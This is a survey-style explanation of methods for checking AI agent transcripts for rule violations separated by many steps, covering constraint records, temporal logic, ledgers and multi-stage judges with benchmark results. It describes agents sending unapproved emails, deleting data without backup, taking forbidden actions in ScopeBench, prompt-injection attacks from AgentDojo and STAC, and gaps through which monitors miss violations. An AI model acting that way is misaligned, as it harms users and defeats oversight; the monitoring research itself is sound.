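Research on inconsistencies in documents offers ways to score the evidence that a judge cites. ContraDoc, a dataset that Li, Raheja and Kumar released in 2023, was an early attempt. It contains 449 documents with an inconsistency and 442 without, averaging 37.5 sentences each, according to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each inconsistent document has only one marked sentence, so a model can get full credit without identifying the statement that this sentence contradicts.

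Tan and colleagues built a version with two marked sentences per document and proposed scores that suit long-range violations well. Let $E$ be the correct set of evidence and $\hat{E}$ the set that the judge cites. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|\hat{E}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}.$$

A stricter score, the evidence hit, is 1 if the judge cites every step in $E$ and 0 otherwise. For the shop's email, $E$ contains steps 1 and 52. A judge that cites only step 52 has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5 and an evidence hit of 0. It may have flagged the email just because mass emails look risky. A judge that cites all 60 steps has an evidence hit of 1, but its precision is $2/60$, or about 3%.

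To find more evidence, Tan and colleagues asked a model for inconsistent sentences, deleted those it named, and asked again until it found no more. They then used a final request to remove doubtful answers. Of the prompting methods they compared, this one extracted evidence best overall with GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. But if the model misses an inconsistency and judges the document consistent on the first reading, the method keeps that verdict. They leave the effect of document length to future work, so their results don't show whether distance makes the evidence harder to find.

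Repeated deletion might help when a judge stops at the most obvious error. After the judge reports the mistyped option at step 23, the tester could delete that step and ask again, and the judge might then report the email. But steps in a run can change which rules and facts apply later, so deleting them is riskier than deleting sentences from an article. Suppose the user approves the text at step 30 and the judge mistakenly reports that approval as inconsistent with the rule from step 1. If the tester deletes step 30 and asks again, the judge will see the rule and the email but no approval, and will wrongly flag the email as a violation.

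## Checking distant steps with written records and rules

A program or a language model can keep a written record of every rule and tool result, adding each one when it first appears, keeping the record up to date, and comparing later actions with it. A judge reading the email at step 52 of the shop run then doesn't need to search for the rule the user set at step 1. The email and one line of the record are enough to show that the email broke the rule, however many steps separate them.

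### Building and using the records

The checker keeps a constraint record and a state table. The constraint record lists each rule with its source step, the person who set it, the actions it covers, and its status (active, lifted or replaced). *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes something similar for teams of agents, where each rule has an identity, a version, a scope, a test and an audit trail. The state table lists objects, their values and the step that reported each value.

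The checker then goes through the transcript once, in order:

1. When someone with authority sets a rule, add it to the constraint record as active. When someone with authority lifts or replaces a rule, change its status and note the step.
2. When the agent changes something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, compare the action with every active rule and with the table's values for the objects it affects.
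3. When a tool call succeeds, enter the values it reports in the state table. If a new value replaces one that the agent set earlier and the task still needs, report the loss before overwriting the entry.
4. For every conflict, report the action and the source step of the entry it conflicts with.

In the shop run, this produces the following entries:

| Step | Event | Entry | Result of the check |
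|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User sets the email rule | No customer email until the user approves the text; active | None needed |
| 12 | Tool reports the backup setting | Old server, backups: off | None needed |
| 18 | Agent corrects the time zone | Configuration file, time zone: correct, still needed | No conflict |
| 39 | Agent restores the template | Configuration file, time zone: wrong | Replaces the needed value from step 18 |
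| 44 | Agent deletes the old database | Old database: deleted | Conflicts with the backup entry from step 12, if deletion requires a backup |
| 52 | Agent emails all customers | Customer email: sent | Breaks the rule from step 1, which is still active |

Each check involves one action and a short list, whether the relevant entry is 21 or 51 steps old. The checker ignores the mistyped option at step 23 because the command failed and changed nothing.

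The deletion is harder to catch than the other two errors because nobody told the agent to make a backup first. In this run, the checker could compare the agent's claim that a backup exists with the entry from step 12. If the agent had deleted the database without comment, the checker would need a standing rule against deleting data without a confirmed copy. A developer can add that rule, but can't list every precaution that a sensible person would take for granted.

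Stated rules can also be hard to extract. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses the difficulty of separating binding instructions from advice. If the shop's user had written "try not to bother customers", a checker that recorded this as a ban would flag every customer email. If a remark such as "whenever it suits" leaves the status of the email rule unclear, the record could mark the rule as disputed and keep both messages so a person can decide. A wrong entry affects every later check, as happened when Zhu and Yuan gave agents an outdated list of constraints.

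### How much work the records save

With $k$ constraints and $n$ steps, the checker makes at most $kn$ comparisons between rules and steps, against $n(n-1)/2$ for a judge that compares every pair of steps. With five constraints, that is 300 instead of 1,770 for 60 steps, and 1,000 instead of 19,900 for 200. The records need fewer comparisons as long as

$$k < \frac{n-1}{2},$$

which allows up to 29 constraints in a 60-step run.

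Many steps only read something, so a checker that tests only state-changing actions makes fewer than 300 comparisons. It must also look up values in the state table, but only in the rows for the objects each action affects. The count excludes the work of writing the records, which requires reading every step carefully.

### A state table for customer-service agents

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives customer-service agents a state table of this kind. A program fills the table only from successful lookups. Before each state-changing call, the program also checks the call against hand-written rules (28 across three domains). It can then allow the call, block it, or return it to the agent with the reason for the conflict.

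In one run, a customer demanded a refund for an uninsured basic economy booking that was more than 24 hours old. The agent looked up the booking, which contained all of these facts, and tried to cancel it anyway. The program blocked the cancellation because the airline's policy didn't allow it.

With three open-weight models, the table and rules raised the share of tasks completed in a single attempt by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points, averaged over four domains. The share completed in all four attempts rose by 5.6 to 8.3 points. But single-attempt success in the telecom domain fell for all three models, and for Kimi K2.5 it fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. These figures don't measure how many violations a judge would catch with the same table.

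A judge would also need to update the table from the replies to state-changing calls. Uddin and colleagues ignore these replies, so an agent has to look up a setting again after changing it, which a judge reading a finished transcript can't do. In the variant of the shop run where the tool reports a finished copy at step 30, if the table were not updated from this reply, it would still list backups as off, and the checker would wrongly flag the deletion.

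### Writing a rule in temporal logic

A program can check the constraint record only if the rules have an exact form. Temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time, provides one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as the dominant language for specifying how agents should behave. Let $\mathbf{G}$ mean "at every step" and $\mathbf{O}$ mean "at this step or some earlier one". The email rule is then

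$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{email} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}),$$

or "always, if the agent sends an email, the user has already approved it". The shop run breaks this rule at step 52.

This version would accept an email with a different text from the one the user approved. Adding a variable $x$ for the text fixes that:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall x\,(\text{email}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(x)).$$

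Changes of mind need another operator. If the user approves the text at step 30 and withdraws the approval at step 40, $\mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}$ remains true at step 52, because the user did approve the text once. The operator $\mathbf{S}$, for "since", handles this case:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{email} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{withdrawn}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{approved})\big).$$

A formula can require an earlier approval that has not been withdrawn. But this works only if the person writing the formula expected a withdrawal. If the user replaces the rule at step 30, someone has to write a new formula.

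Whether an agent meets a requirement depends on later steps rather than earlier ones. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) give the example $\mathbf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{cite})$, where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at this step or some later one", which requires the agent to eventually cite something after every search. A program can block a forbidden email before the agent sends it, but it can't establish that a citation is missing until the run ends. *VIGIL* (2026) also checks whole runs against temporal rules, and its solver identifies the tool call that broke a rule.

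### Temporal rules on recorded agent runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this approach on existing transcripts. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval or similar permission before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. A program sorted tool calls into these types by matching words in the tools' names, and an existing monitoring program then checked the calls against the rules.

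They used three sets of runs. AgentDojo tests whether outsiders can misdirect an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 71.8% (347 of 483) |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
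| AgentDojo, ordinary runs | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 23.6% (71 of 301) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

The AgentDojo results don't show that the rules connected distant steps. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user writes one message at the start and never replies to a proposal. The rule "no transfer without earlier approval" therefore flags every transfer, just as a list of risky tools would. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests, the user gives permission before a state-changing call in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection on it.

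A more specific rule did use earlier steps, flagging a bank transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in account data the agent had already retrieved. Compared with flagging every transfer, this lowered false alarms on ordinary banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 runs with various models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Such a rule depends on a reliable history, so the checker should trust only values from lookups that the agent itself made.

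Matching words in tool names caused extraction errors. The program initially treated some unrelated Slack tools as approvals because their names contained "ack", which it matched as short for "acknowledge". Correcting this and a similar error raised detection of successful AgentDojo attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%. In one STAC chain, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The program counts the agent's own call as approval and raises no alarm, although the chain is an attack.

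The low detection rate on R-Judge has a different cause. Most of its unsafe records involve the meaning of text, such as private information in a message or bad advice, and rules about the order of tool calls can't detect these problems.

Elkoussy and Perez used temporal rules to score agents, not to find attacks. They ran seven models on artificial procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls, and generated the rules from a correct run of each procedure. Agents had the most trouble with rules about the overall order of calls, satisfying 11% to 69% of them depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied 15% of these rules but gave the correct answer in 94% of runs.

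In some tasks, the order of steps matters even if the answer is right, as when a nurse has to check for allergies before giving a drug. In others, a different order may be harmless, but a rule copied from one correct run will still flag it. The rules are also fixed before the run starts, so Elkoussy and Perez leave procedures that change during a run for future work.

### Eight rules for a refund desk

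The rule checker in Mohammadi's refund experiment shows what a simple record can catch. It keeps a pool of known values, starting with the customer's email address and order number from the request. Each successful tool call adds the values in its result, and failed calls add nothing. The checker then applies eight rules:

| Rule | Earlier evidence it uses |
|---|---|
| Tool arguments such as product codes must be in the pool | The request and all earlier results |
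| The agent may check eligibility only for an order it has looked up | The order lookup |
| A refund needs a passed eligibility check | The eligibility check |
| The refund must equal the authorised amount | The eligibility check |
| The order must belong to the verified customer | The customer and order lookups |
| The agent may not refund an order twice | Any sign of an earlier refund |
| The run must end with its only reply | All steps |
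| The run must contain a refund or an escalation | All steps |

The checker caught all 200 faults of four types: invented products, skipped eligibility checks, excessive refunds and early stops. It raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs, but this was guaranteed because the script that produced them follows every rule. The same lookups would work in a 600-step run because the checker never has to search backwards, but Mohammadi tested only six-step runs.

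The checker caught none of the 100 faults of the other two types. When the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, every value is in the pool and no rule requires the policy lookup. When the agent adds an invented promise to its reply, no rule applies because the checker doesn't read the reply.

Mohammadi later added a ninth rule that required the exact order of calls in the script. It caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging any correct scripted runs. But when a language model handled the requests at the same simulated desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. The agent escalated more than once in 25 of these runs, escalated without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in 2. Some runs are counted more than once.

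A looser version that allowed extra calls still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check. The other ten deviated only by repeating calls. The 17 runs may not be faulty, because the desk's written procedure requires the check before the agent moves money, and an escalation moves none. A language-model judge told to check each step flagged four of the 47 runs, so it accepted more of these variations, but there are no human labels to show which flags were right.

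A program can check only the details in a reply that it can match to an earlier record. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every name, file path or number in an agent's answer must appear in an earlier tool result. Of Mohammadi's four invented promises, only the apology voucher contains a number ("10 EUR"), so this rule would probably catch that one and miss the other three. The step-checking judge had the same weakness.

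### Records written by a language model

A language model can write a record that includes details a fixed program would miss. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a 12-billion-parameter model summarise each run as a "ledger" of the agent's actions and their outcomes, without telling it which rules it would later check. The model then checked each rule using only the ledger. The researchers compared this method with rereading the full transcript for every rule, on 900 runs from three benchmarks.

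The ledger significantly improved results on four of eight rule sets and made no significant difference on the other four. The set most relevant to long-range violations has four rules that require combining several facts, such as the user's messages and a later email. The table shows the AUC for each, where 0.5 is chance.

| Rule | 12B model, full transcript | 31B model, full transcript | 12B model, ledger |
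|---|---|---|---|
| No email to an outside address that the user didn't mention | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| No email to any recipient that the user didn't mention | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| No address in a spreadsheet that the user didn't mention | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| No more than 100 dollars in total payments | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Nearly all of the ledger's advantage comes from the second rule, so this is weak evidence that ledgers help with long-range violations in general. The advantage also mostly disappeared when the model reading the full transcript had to list the relevant actions first. Writing the actions down may therefore matter more than hiding the transcript. With a ledger, the actions are listed once, whereas a judge that rereads the transcript has to list them again for every rule. Checking eight rules separately took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run with a ledger, including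 the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 with rereading. For a single rule, the ledger used slightly more tokens than rereading.

The ledger's format affected which details it kept. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Ledgers written in ordinary prose recorded this detail with the action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% for ledgers with fixed sections. One fixed-section ledger combined ten purchases into a single line and omitted the amount, which would make a spending limit impossible to check.

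They also tested a record that a program extracted by fixed rules. It did best on τ-bench rules about single actions but no better than chance on rules that combined several facts, partly because it left out the user's messages. Such a record would not help with the shop's email, since the rule is in the user's first message.

Ledgers did worse than full transcripts when the evidence was in long files or command outputs (an AUC of 0.77 against 0.90), or when a rule depended on what a message meant. They also caused false alarms when they didn't record whether the user or the agent had acted. If a ledger leaves out a fact, every later check misses it, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcript as well.

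### Combining a mechanical check with a judge

A program can prove some violations without interpreting text, and a judge can look for the rest. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses both on 30 security-testing tasks. In each task, an agent has to find a secret code that it can reach only by taking an action the user's instructions forbid. In one, the agent may read support tickets but not change who owns them, and the code is in a ticket that it can read only after reassigning the ticket to itself.

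If the agent submits the code, it must have broken the rule. If it doesn't, a judge searches the run for a forbidden action. Let $M = 1$ if the agent submits the code and $J = 1$ if the judge finds a violation. The combined verdict is

$$\hat{Y} = M + (1 - M)\,J,$$

so the judge can add violations but can't overturn a proven one.

Eight models produced 1,440 runs under these restrictions. The mechanical check proved 227 violations, and the judge reported 331 more. In 46 of those 331 runs, the code appeared in a tool result but the agent never submitted it, so a program that searched the transcript for the code would also have caught these violations. In the other 285, the agent took a forbidden action without obtaining the code. To catch these, a program would need a list of every forbidden address, account and operation, including their aliases.

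To check the judge, an expert labelled 100 of the runs without a submitted code, half of which the judge had flagged. The expert didn't know the judge's verdicts. Of the 50 flagged runs, the expert considered 36 violations and 14 acceptable. If this proportion holds for all 331 reports, about 240 are real violations. The expert found no violations among the 50 unflagged runs, but with a sample that small, up to about 7% of all unflagged runs, or roughly 60, could still contain one.

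Some of the false alarms may be borderline cases. In a separate set of 100 runs that five people labeled, the judge wrongly flagged nine, eight of which at least one person had also flagged.

For each task, the judge received a written guide to the forbidden systems, accounts and operations, including any exceptions. This guide was much like a constraint record that a person has already checked. Caldwell and colleagues therefore measured how well a judge finds a forbidden action when it is given the rules. A judge that first had to extract the rules from a long conversation would probably do worse.

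## Judges that search and trace across the transcript

A written record helps only with the rules and facts it contains. A judge can instead search the transcript for evidence relevant to each step. Researchers have built several such judges, but they mostly test them on finding the error that made a run fail, or any annotated error. They rarely report separate results for errors that require evidence from distant steps to detect.

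### Quoting the conflict and following the error

TRAJDEBUG, by Qi and colleagues, looks for the decisive error in a failed run. A language model first rewrites every step at three lengths, with limits of 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. It is prompted to preserve constraints, names, numbers and error messages even in the shortest version. When the judge examines a step, it receives that step, the task instructions and the two preceding steps in the most detail, the three steps before those at medium length, and everything earlier in the shortest version.

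To report the email at step 52 of the shop run, the judge would have to quote both the email and the rule it breaks. The task instructions accompany every step, so the judge still sees the rule clearly at step 52. At step 44, however, the judge would see only the shortest version of the tool report from step 12 and of any rule the user changed midway.

The judge then groups errors that contradict the same rule or fact. For each group, it decides whether the agent later corrected the error and whether the error had a lasting effect. Lasting effects include irreversible changes, false beliefs that shape later steps or the result, and repairs made only after more than half the run had passed. The judge discards errors without a lasting effect. In the shop run, it would discard the mistyped option at step 23 and keep the email. Finally, a language model picks the remaining error that best explains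 the failure.

The method addresses several reasons a judge misses errors. The shortened history keeps early evidence in view, the paired quotations make the judge connect that evidence to the error, and the check for lasting effects stops harmless slips from outweighing serious errors.

Qi and colleagues tested TRAJDEBUG on seven sets of failed runs, using Qwen3-235B as the judge. TRAJDEBUG named the exact decisive step in 34.1% of runs, averaged over the sets. The same model scored 25.7% when given the run in a single prompt, and the best single-prompt model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 31.3%. Three other multi-stage methods, also running on Qwen, scored between 18.8% and 23.7%, all below Qwen's single-prompt score, so splitting the work into stages does not by itself improve accuracy.

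TRAJDEBUG's lead over the best single prompt is small on some datasets. On 400 customer-service runs, TRAJDEBUG got 211 right and Gemini got 210. On 86 coding runs averaging about 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG got 21 right and the best single prompts got 15.

Accuracy on these two sets depended heavily on the shortened history. When Qi and colleagues replaced it with truncation, average accuracy fell from 38.6% to 17.6%, below the 30.1% of a single prompt with the same model. Removing the requirement for quotations lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, and removing the check for lasting effects lowered it by 7.3. Raising the character limit had not improved accuracy with a single prompt, so the choice of what to keep from each step probably matters more than the amount kept.

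All methods did worse on longer runs. The alternatives fell from between 35% and 50% on short runs to at most about 14% on the longest, where TRAJDEBUG stayed above 20%. The length groups combine runs from different benchmarks, so the kind of task changes along with the length.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses help an agent. They gave GLM-5.1 a diagnosis of each of its failed runs and let it try again, which raised its average success rate from 78.1% to 88.9%. A diagnosis from a single prompt raised it to 87.3%. Some of both gains may be luck, because they didn't test a second attempt without a diagnosis. In a stricter test, they collected diagnoses from a third of the tasks and gave them to the agent for the remaining 176. The agent solved 148 of these, compared with 138 without diagnoses and 140 with diagnoses from a single prompt.

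### Retrieving suspicious steps from very long runs

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on much longer runs. It contains 1,140 failed runs of software repair, terminal work, travel planning, customer service and web tasks. The median run has 145 steps and the longest has 728. Human annotators marked each run's root cause, defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. A median of 48 steps followed the root cause.

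People find this task hard too. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts resolved the disagreements, so the final labels should be more reliable than a single annotator's, but a judge's score is still better compared with 40.3% than with 100%.

The accompanying method, RCTA, works as follows:

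1. Divide the transcript into segments of roughly 32,000 characters or less. A language model summarises each segment with the task in view and lists steps that may be related to the failure.
2. Combine the summaries into an outline of the whole run.
3. Retrieve the original text of up to 80 listed steps.
4. For each of these steps, add the nearest relevant earlier message in which one agent instructs another, if the log contains one.
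5. Ask the model whether the error was already in that instruction or arose when an agent carried it out, and have it name the root cause.

RCTA mainly helps a judge find evidence it would otherwise miss, and its last step also helps the judge connect an action to an earlier instruction. But it retrieves steps that look related to the failure, and the evidence for a long-range violation often includes a step with nothing wrong in it, such as the correct, unremarkable tool report at step 12 of the shop run. In a run long enough to need several segments, that report might reach the final prompt only if a summary happened to mention it.

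The table shows how often each method identified the exact step, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. ECHO, the strongest of the five baselines, shows the model different parts of the log at different levels of detail and combines several analyses by vote. *FALAT* traces dependencies between decisions, tool results and messages.

| Method | All runs | 10–63 steps | 64–129 steps | 130–172 steps | 173–220 steps | 221–728 steps |
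|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 7.6% | 21.4% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| *FALAT* | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 27.9% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 34.8% | 18.5% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 23.6% |

RCTA's accuracy drops after the shortest group and then stays roughly level. The mix of tasks may explain part of this. RCTA did unusually well on software runs (38.3%, against 7.8% for ECHO), and many of these fall in the longest group because they average 287 steps. On the customer-services runs, which average 55 steps, RCTA got 27 of 108 right and ECHO got 24.

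Scores also depend on the model used. On a sample of 200 runs, RCTA scored 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, compared with 18.5% and 20.5%, respectively, for ECHO. *FALAT* rose from 2.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 18.0% with Kimi K3, so its scores in the table may reflect the weaker model as much as the method.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also removed parts of RCTA one at a time. Each removal lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.0 points, but each drop could be due to chance. The largest drop came from replacing the retrieved steps with evenly spaced ones and hiding their positions. This made the true root cause 31.5 points less likely to be among the selected steps, but lowered accuracy by only 6.0 points. Even when the retrieved steps included the root cause, the judge often chose a different step.

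RCTA's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. In three attempts at the same 30 runs, it scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and it picked the same step in any two attempts in only 50% to 57% of runs. A small gain from a single attempt is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

### Following dependencies between steps

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) has a language model draw a graph of which steps depend on which. The model first lists small mistakes in the run, then draws arrows around them. It draws an arrow from step $p$ to step $q$ only if $p$ came before $q$, $q$ would not have happened without $p$, and $p$ was enough to bring about $q$. The model then uses the graph and the full transcript to propose a decisive error.

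A second stage checks the steps connected to that proposal, following the arrows backward and forward. For each step $i$, a language model imagines how the run would have ended if every step up to $i$ had been correct. Let $S_i$ be the similarity between that imagined outcome and the correct answer. The improvement credited to step $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}.$$

The search moves to the connected step with the largest improvement and stops when no step has a positive one. The model then makes its final choice from the steps on this path. The search doesn't rerun the agents, so the result depends on how accurately the model predicts the outcomes. It also uses the correct answer, which someone checking an agent's real work usually doesn't have.

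In one case, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. They answered "k", but the correct character was a backtick. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the coordinating agent passed them on unchecked. At step 12, another agent made up a solution from them. The graph pointed to step 9, but the search then moved to step 12 and correctly identified it as the decisive error.

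Wang, Wang and colleagues tested DCFA with six language models on Who&When. On the 126 shorter runs, which average 8.7 steps, it found the decisive step 44.8% of the time, compared with 32.3% for ECHO. On the 58 longer runs, which average 51.6 steps, it did so 20.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for ECHO, a difference of two or three runs. The second stage added 1.9 points on the shorter runs and 3.5 on the longer ones, and raised the time per run from about 32 seconds to 300. DCFA's larger gain over ECHO on the shorter runs suggests that it mostly helps a judge choose between competing errors and helps less with distant evidence.

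A more basic limitation for long-range violations is that an arrow means one step caused another, but an agent that breaks a rule acts as if the rule weren't there. The shop's agent would have sent the email at step 52 even if the user had never set the rule at step 1, so the two steps fail the second condition and get no arrow. The backup report at step 12 and the deletion at step 44 get no arrow for the same reason. To catch these errors, a graph would need arrows from each rule or tool result to the later actions it applies to, whether or not it influenced them.

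### Separate judges for separate questions

A judge that has to look for every kind of error at once may overlook some of them. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, divide the work among judges that each ask one question about the agent's goal, plan and actions. They tested six judges on web-research runs from TRAIL. The judges check whether:

- each step is consistent with earlier context and instructions
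- the agent follows its plan
- the plan is good
- the agent chooses suitable tools
- it calls those tools correctly and reads their results correctly
- it wastes effort

Each judge also receives a description of the agent system and one or two worked examples from other runs. The approach is meant to help judges that have the evidence but fail to identify what to check.

The test set has 59 runs with 281 annotated errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the model behind the judges.

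| Judge | Errors noticed | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 54–55% | 31% |
| One judge, told how the agent was built | 54–55% | 49% |
| Six specialised judges together | 95% | 86% |

When the single judge was given a description of the agent, it noticed about as many errors as before but was much better at locating them. So some of the 55-point gap in location comes from this description rather than from splitting the work. The six judges also had worked examples and six chances to notice each error. A fairer baseline would give the single judge the same examples and run it six times.

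The noticed and located figures also depend on how strictly the grader matches a judge's comments to the annotated errors. Human reviewers credited the tool-calling judge with noticing 96.9% of the errors assigned to it, while a language model grading the same prompts credited it with 78.6%.

These percentages all measure recall. The individual judges' precision in locating errors ranged from 35% for plan quality to 88% for tool calling. Jia and colleagues argue that the true precision is probably higher because the TRAIL annotators missed some errors, so a flag counted as false may be correct.

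A different problem is that the 86% seems to come without a false-alarm rate. Each judge's published precision, recall and accuracy fit a count over the 281 annotated errors alone, where a false positive is a real error that the judge found but the annotators had assigned to another judge. For example, the judge that checks whether the agent follows its plan located about 89 errors, of which 56 were assigned to it, for a precision of 63%. A developer would want to know about the other 33 as well. The count leaves out false alarms on sound steps, which would waste the developer's time.

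### Inspecting the environment

Sometimes the evidence a judge needs isn't in the transcript. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that only read the transcript with judges that can also use tools to gather evidence. Its 155 tasks and 516 runs cover web search, files and databases, and office software. For search tasks, the judge can browse the web. For the other tasks, a program replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge can then inspect.

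In one example, an agent had to find the release date of the latest version of a technical report and answered 9 August 2025. A judge without tools couldn't determine whether that was right, but a judge with a browser opened the report's page, found the date 19 September 2025 and rejected the answer.

The judges with tools had an average F1 of 0.72, 0.13 higher than the judges that only read. Shi and colleagues tested them with two models, GPT-5 mini on a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2. An F1 of 0.72 is only slightly better than the 0.67 that a judge would score by passing every run in a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

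Inspecting the environment can make some long-range violations easier to catch because the judge no longer needs distant evidence. In the shop run, the judge could open the configuration file and see the wrong time zone without comparing steps 18 and 39, as long as it knew which time zone was correct. It could also check whether a backup of the database exists. Inspection would help much less with the email. The mail server would show that the agent sent it, which is already clear from the transcript, and the judge would still have to connect the email to the rule from step 1. Inspecting a rebuilt final state also can't reveal damage that the agent caused and later repaired.

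### Training a small judge on step labels

Rahman and colleagues, who built the Traverse benchmark, trained a judge specifically to find faulty steps. Scout is a language model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models they compared it with. It learned from runs in which every step has a label marking it as correct or incorrect. Let $r_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct, $r_w$ the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong, and $v$ a term for its verdict on the whole run. The reward in training combines them as

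$$R = r_c \cdot r_w + v.$$

The product discourages Scout from giving every step the same label. Suppose 3 of the 60 steps in a run are wrong. A judge that marks every step as correct labels 95% of the steps correctly, but its product is $1 \times 0 = 0$. A judge that marks every step as wrong also gets 0. A judge that recognises 54 of the 57 correct steps and 2 of the 3 wrong ones gets about 0.63.

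Scout is better than the general-purpose judges at finding the first mistake, perhaps partly because it learned what the annotators count as a mistake, while a general-purpose judge has to infer this from its instructions. Learning the annotators' standard could be a drawback for detecting long-range violations. The shop's email might be labeled "correct" under the Traverse definition, and a judge trained on such labels could learn to pass it.

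The training addresses how a judge weighs evidence and when it flags a violation. It doesn't give the judge a new way to find a distant rule, although a judge could learn to look for distant rules if enough of its training runs required it.

### Gains on errors that need distant evidence

None of these studies measures accuracy by evidence span. The closest result comes from Qi and colleagues' own benchmark, where almost every decisive error contradicts the task instructions or an earlier part of the run. With the same Qwen model, TRAJDEBUG raised accuracy over a single prompt from 42.8% to 52.8% on the customer-service runs and from 17.4% to 24.4% on the coding runs. These gains therefore come mostly from errors that need evidence from outside the faulty step, but the distance to that evidence wasn't recorded. The task instructions are also always beside the step the judge examines.

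RCTA's results indicate more directly that placing an earlier instruction beside a later action can help. In the 200-run sample, 80 runs contain explicit instructions from one agent to another, and in 41 of these the annotated root cause is such an instruction. Removing the retrieved instructions lowered accuracy on these 41 runs by 26.8 points but made no difference on the other 39. The subgroup is small, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. In these 41 runs, a later agent also followed a wrong instruction, which is a different failure from breaking a rule.

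Zhang, Feng and colleagues also counted the steps from the root cause to the end of the run, which is a different distance from the evidence span. RCTA's accuracy didn't consistently fall as this number grew. On travel-planning runs, accuracy rose from 16.3% when at most 16 steps followed the root cause to 21.4% when at least 88 did. On web tasks, it fell from 46.9% when at most 9 steps followed to 16.7% when at least 34 did.

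The table shows three of the specialised judges, which allow a rough comparison between kinds of error. The same error can count for more than one judge.

| What the judge compares | Annotated errors | Noticed | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step with earlier context and instructions | 140 | 83% | 72% |
| Actions with the agent's earlier plan | 65 | 89% | 86% |
| Tool calls with their requirements and results | 128 | 97% | 41% |

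Errors in tool calls, which a reader can often recognise from a single step, were the easiest to detect but the hardest to locate. The two judges that compare a step with earlier text did better at locating errors, so needing earlier text doesn't seem to be the main reason judges fail to identify the right step. Severity made more difference for the judge that checks earlier context and instructions, which detected 95% of high-impact errors but only 59% of low-impact ones. It might well miss a minor breach of an early rule.
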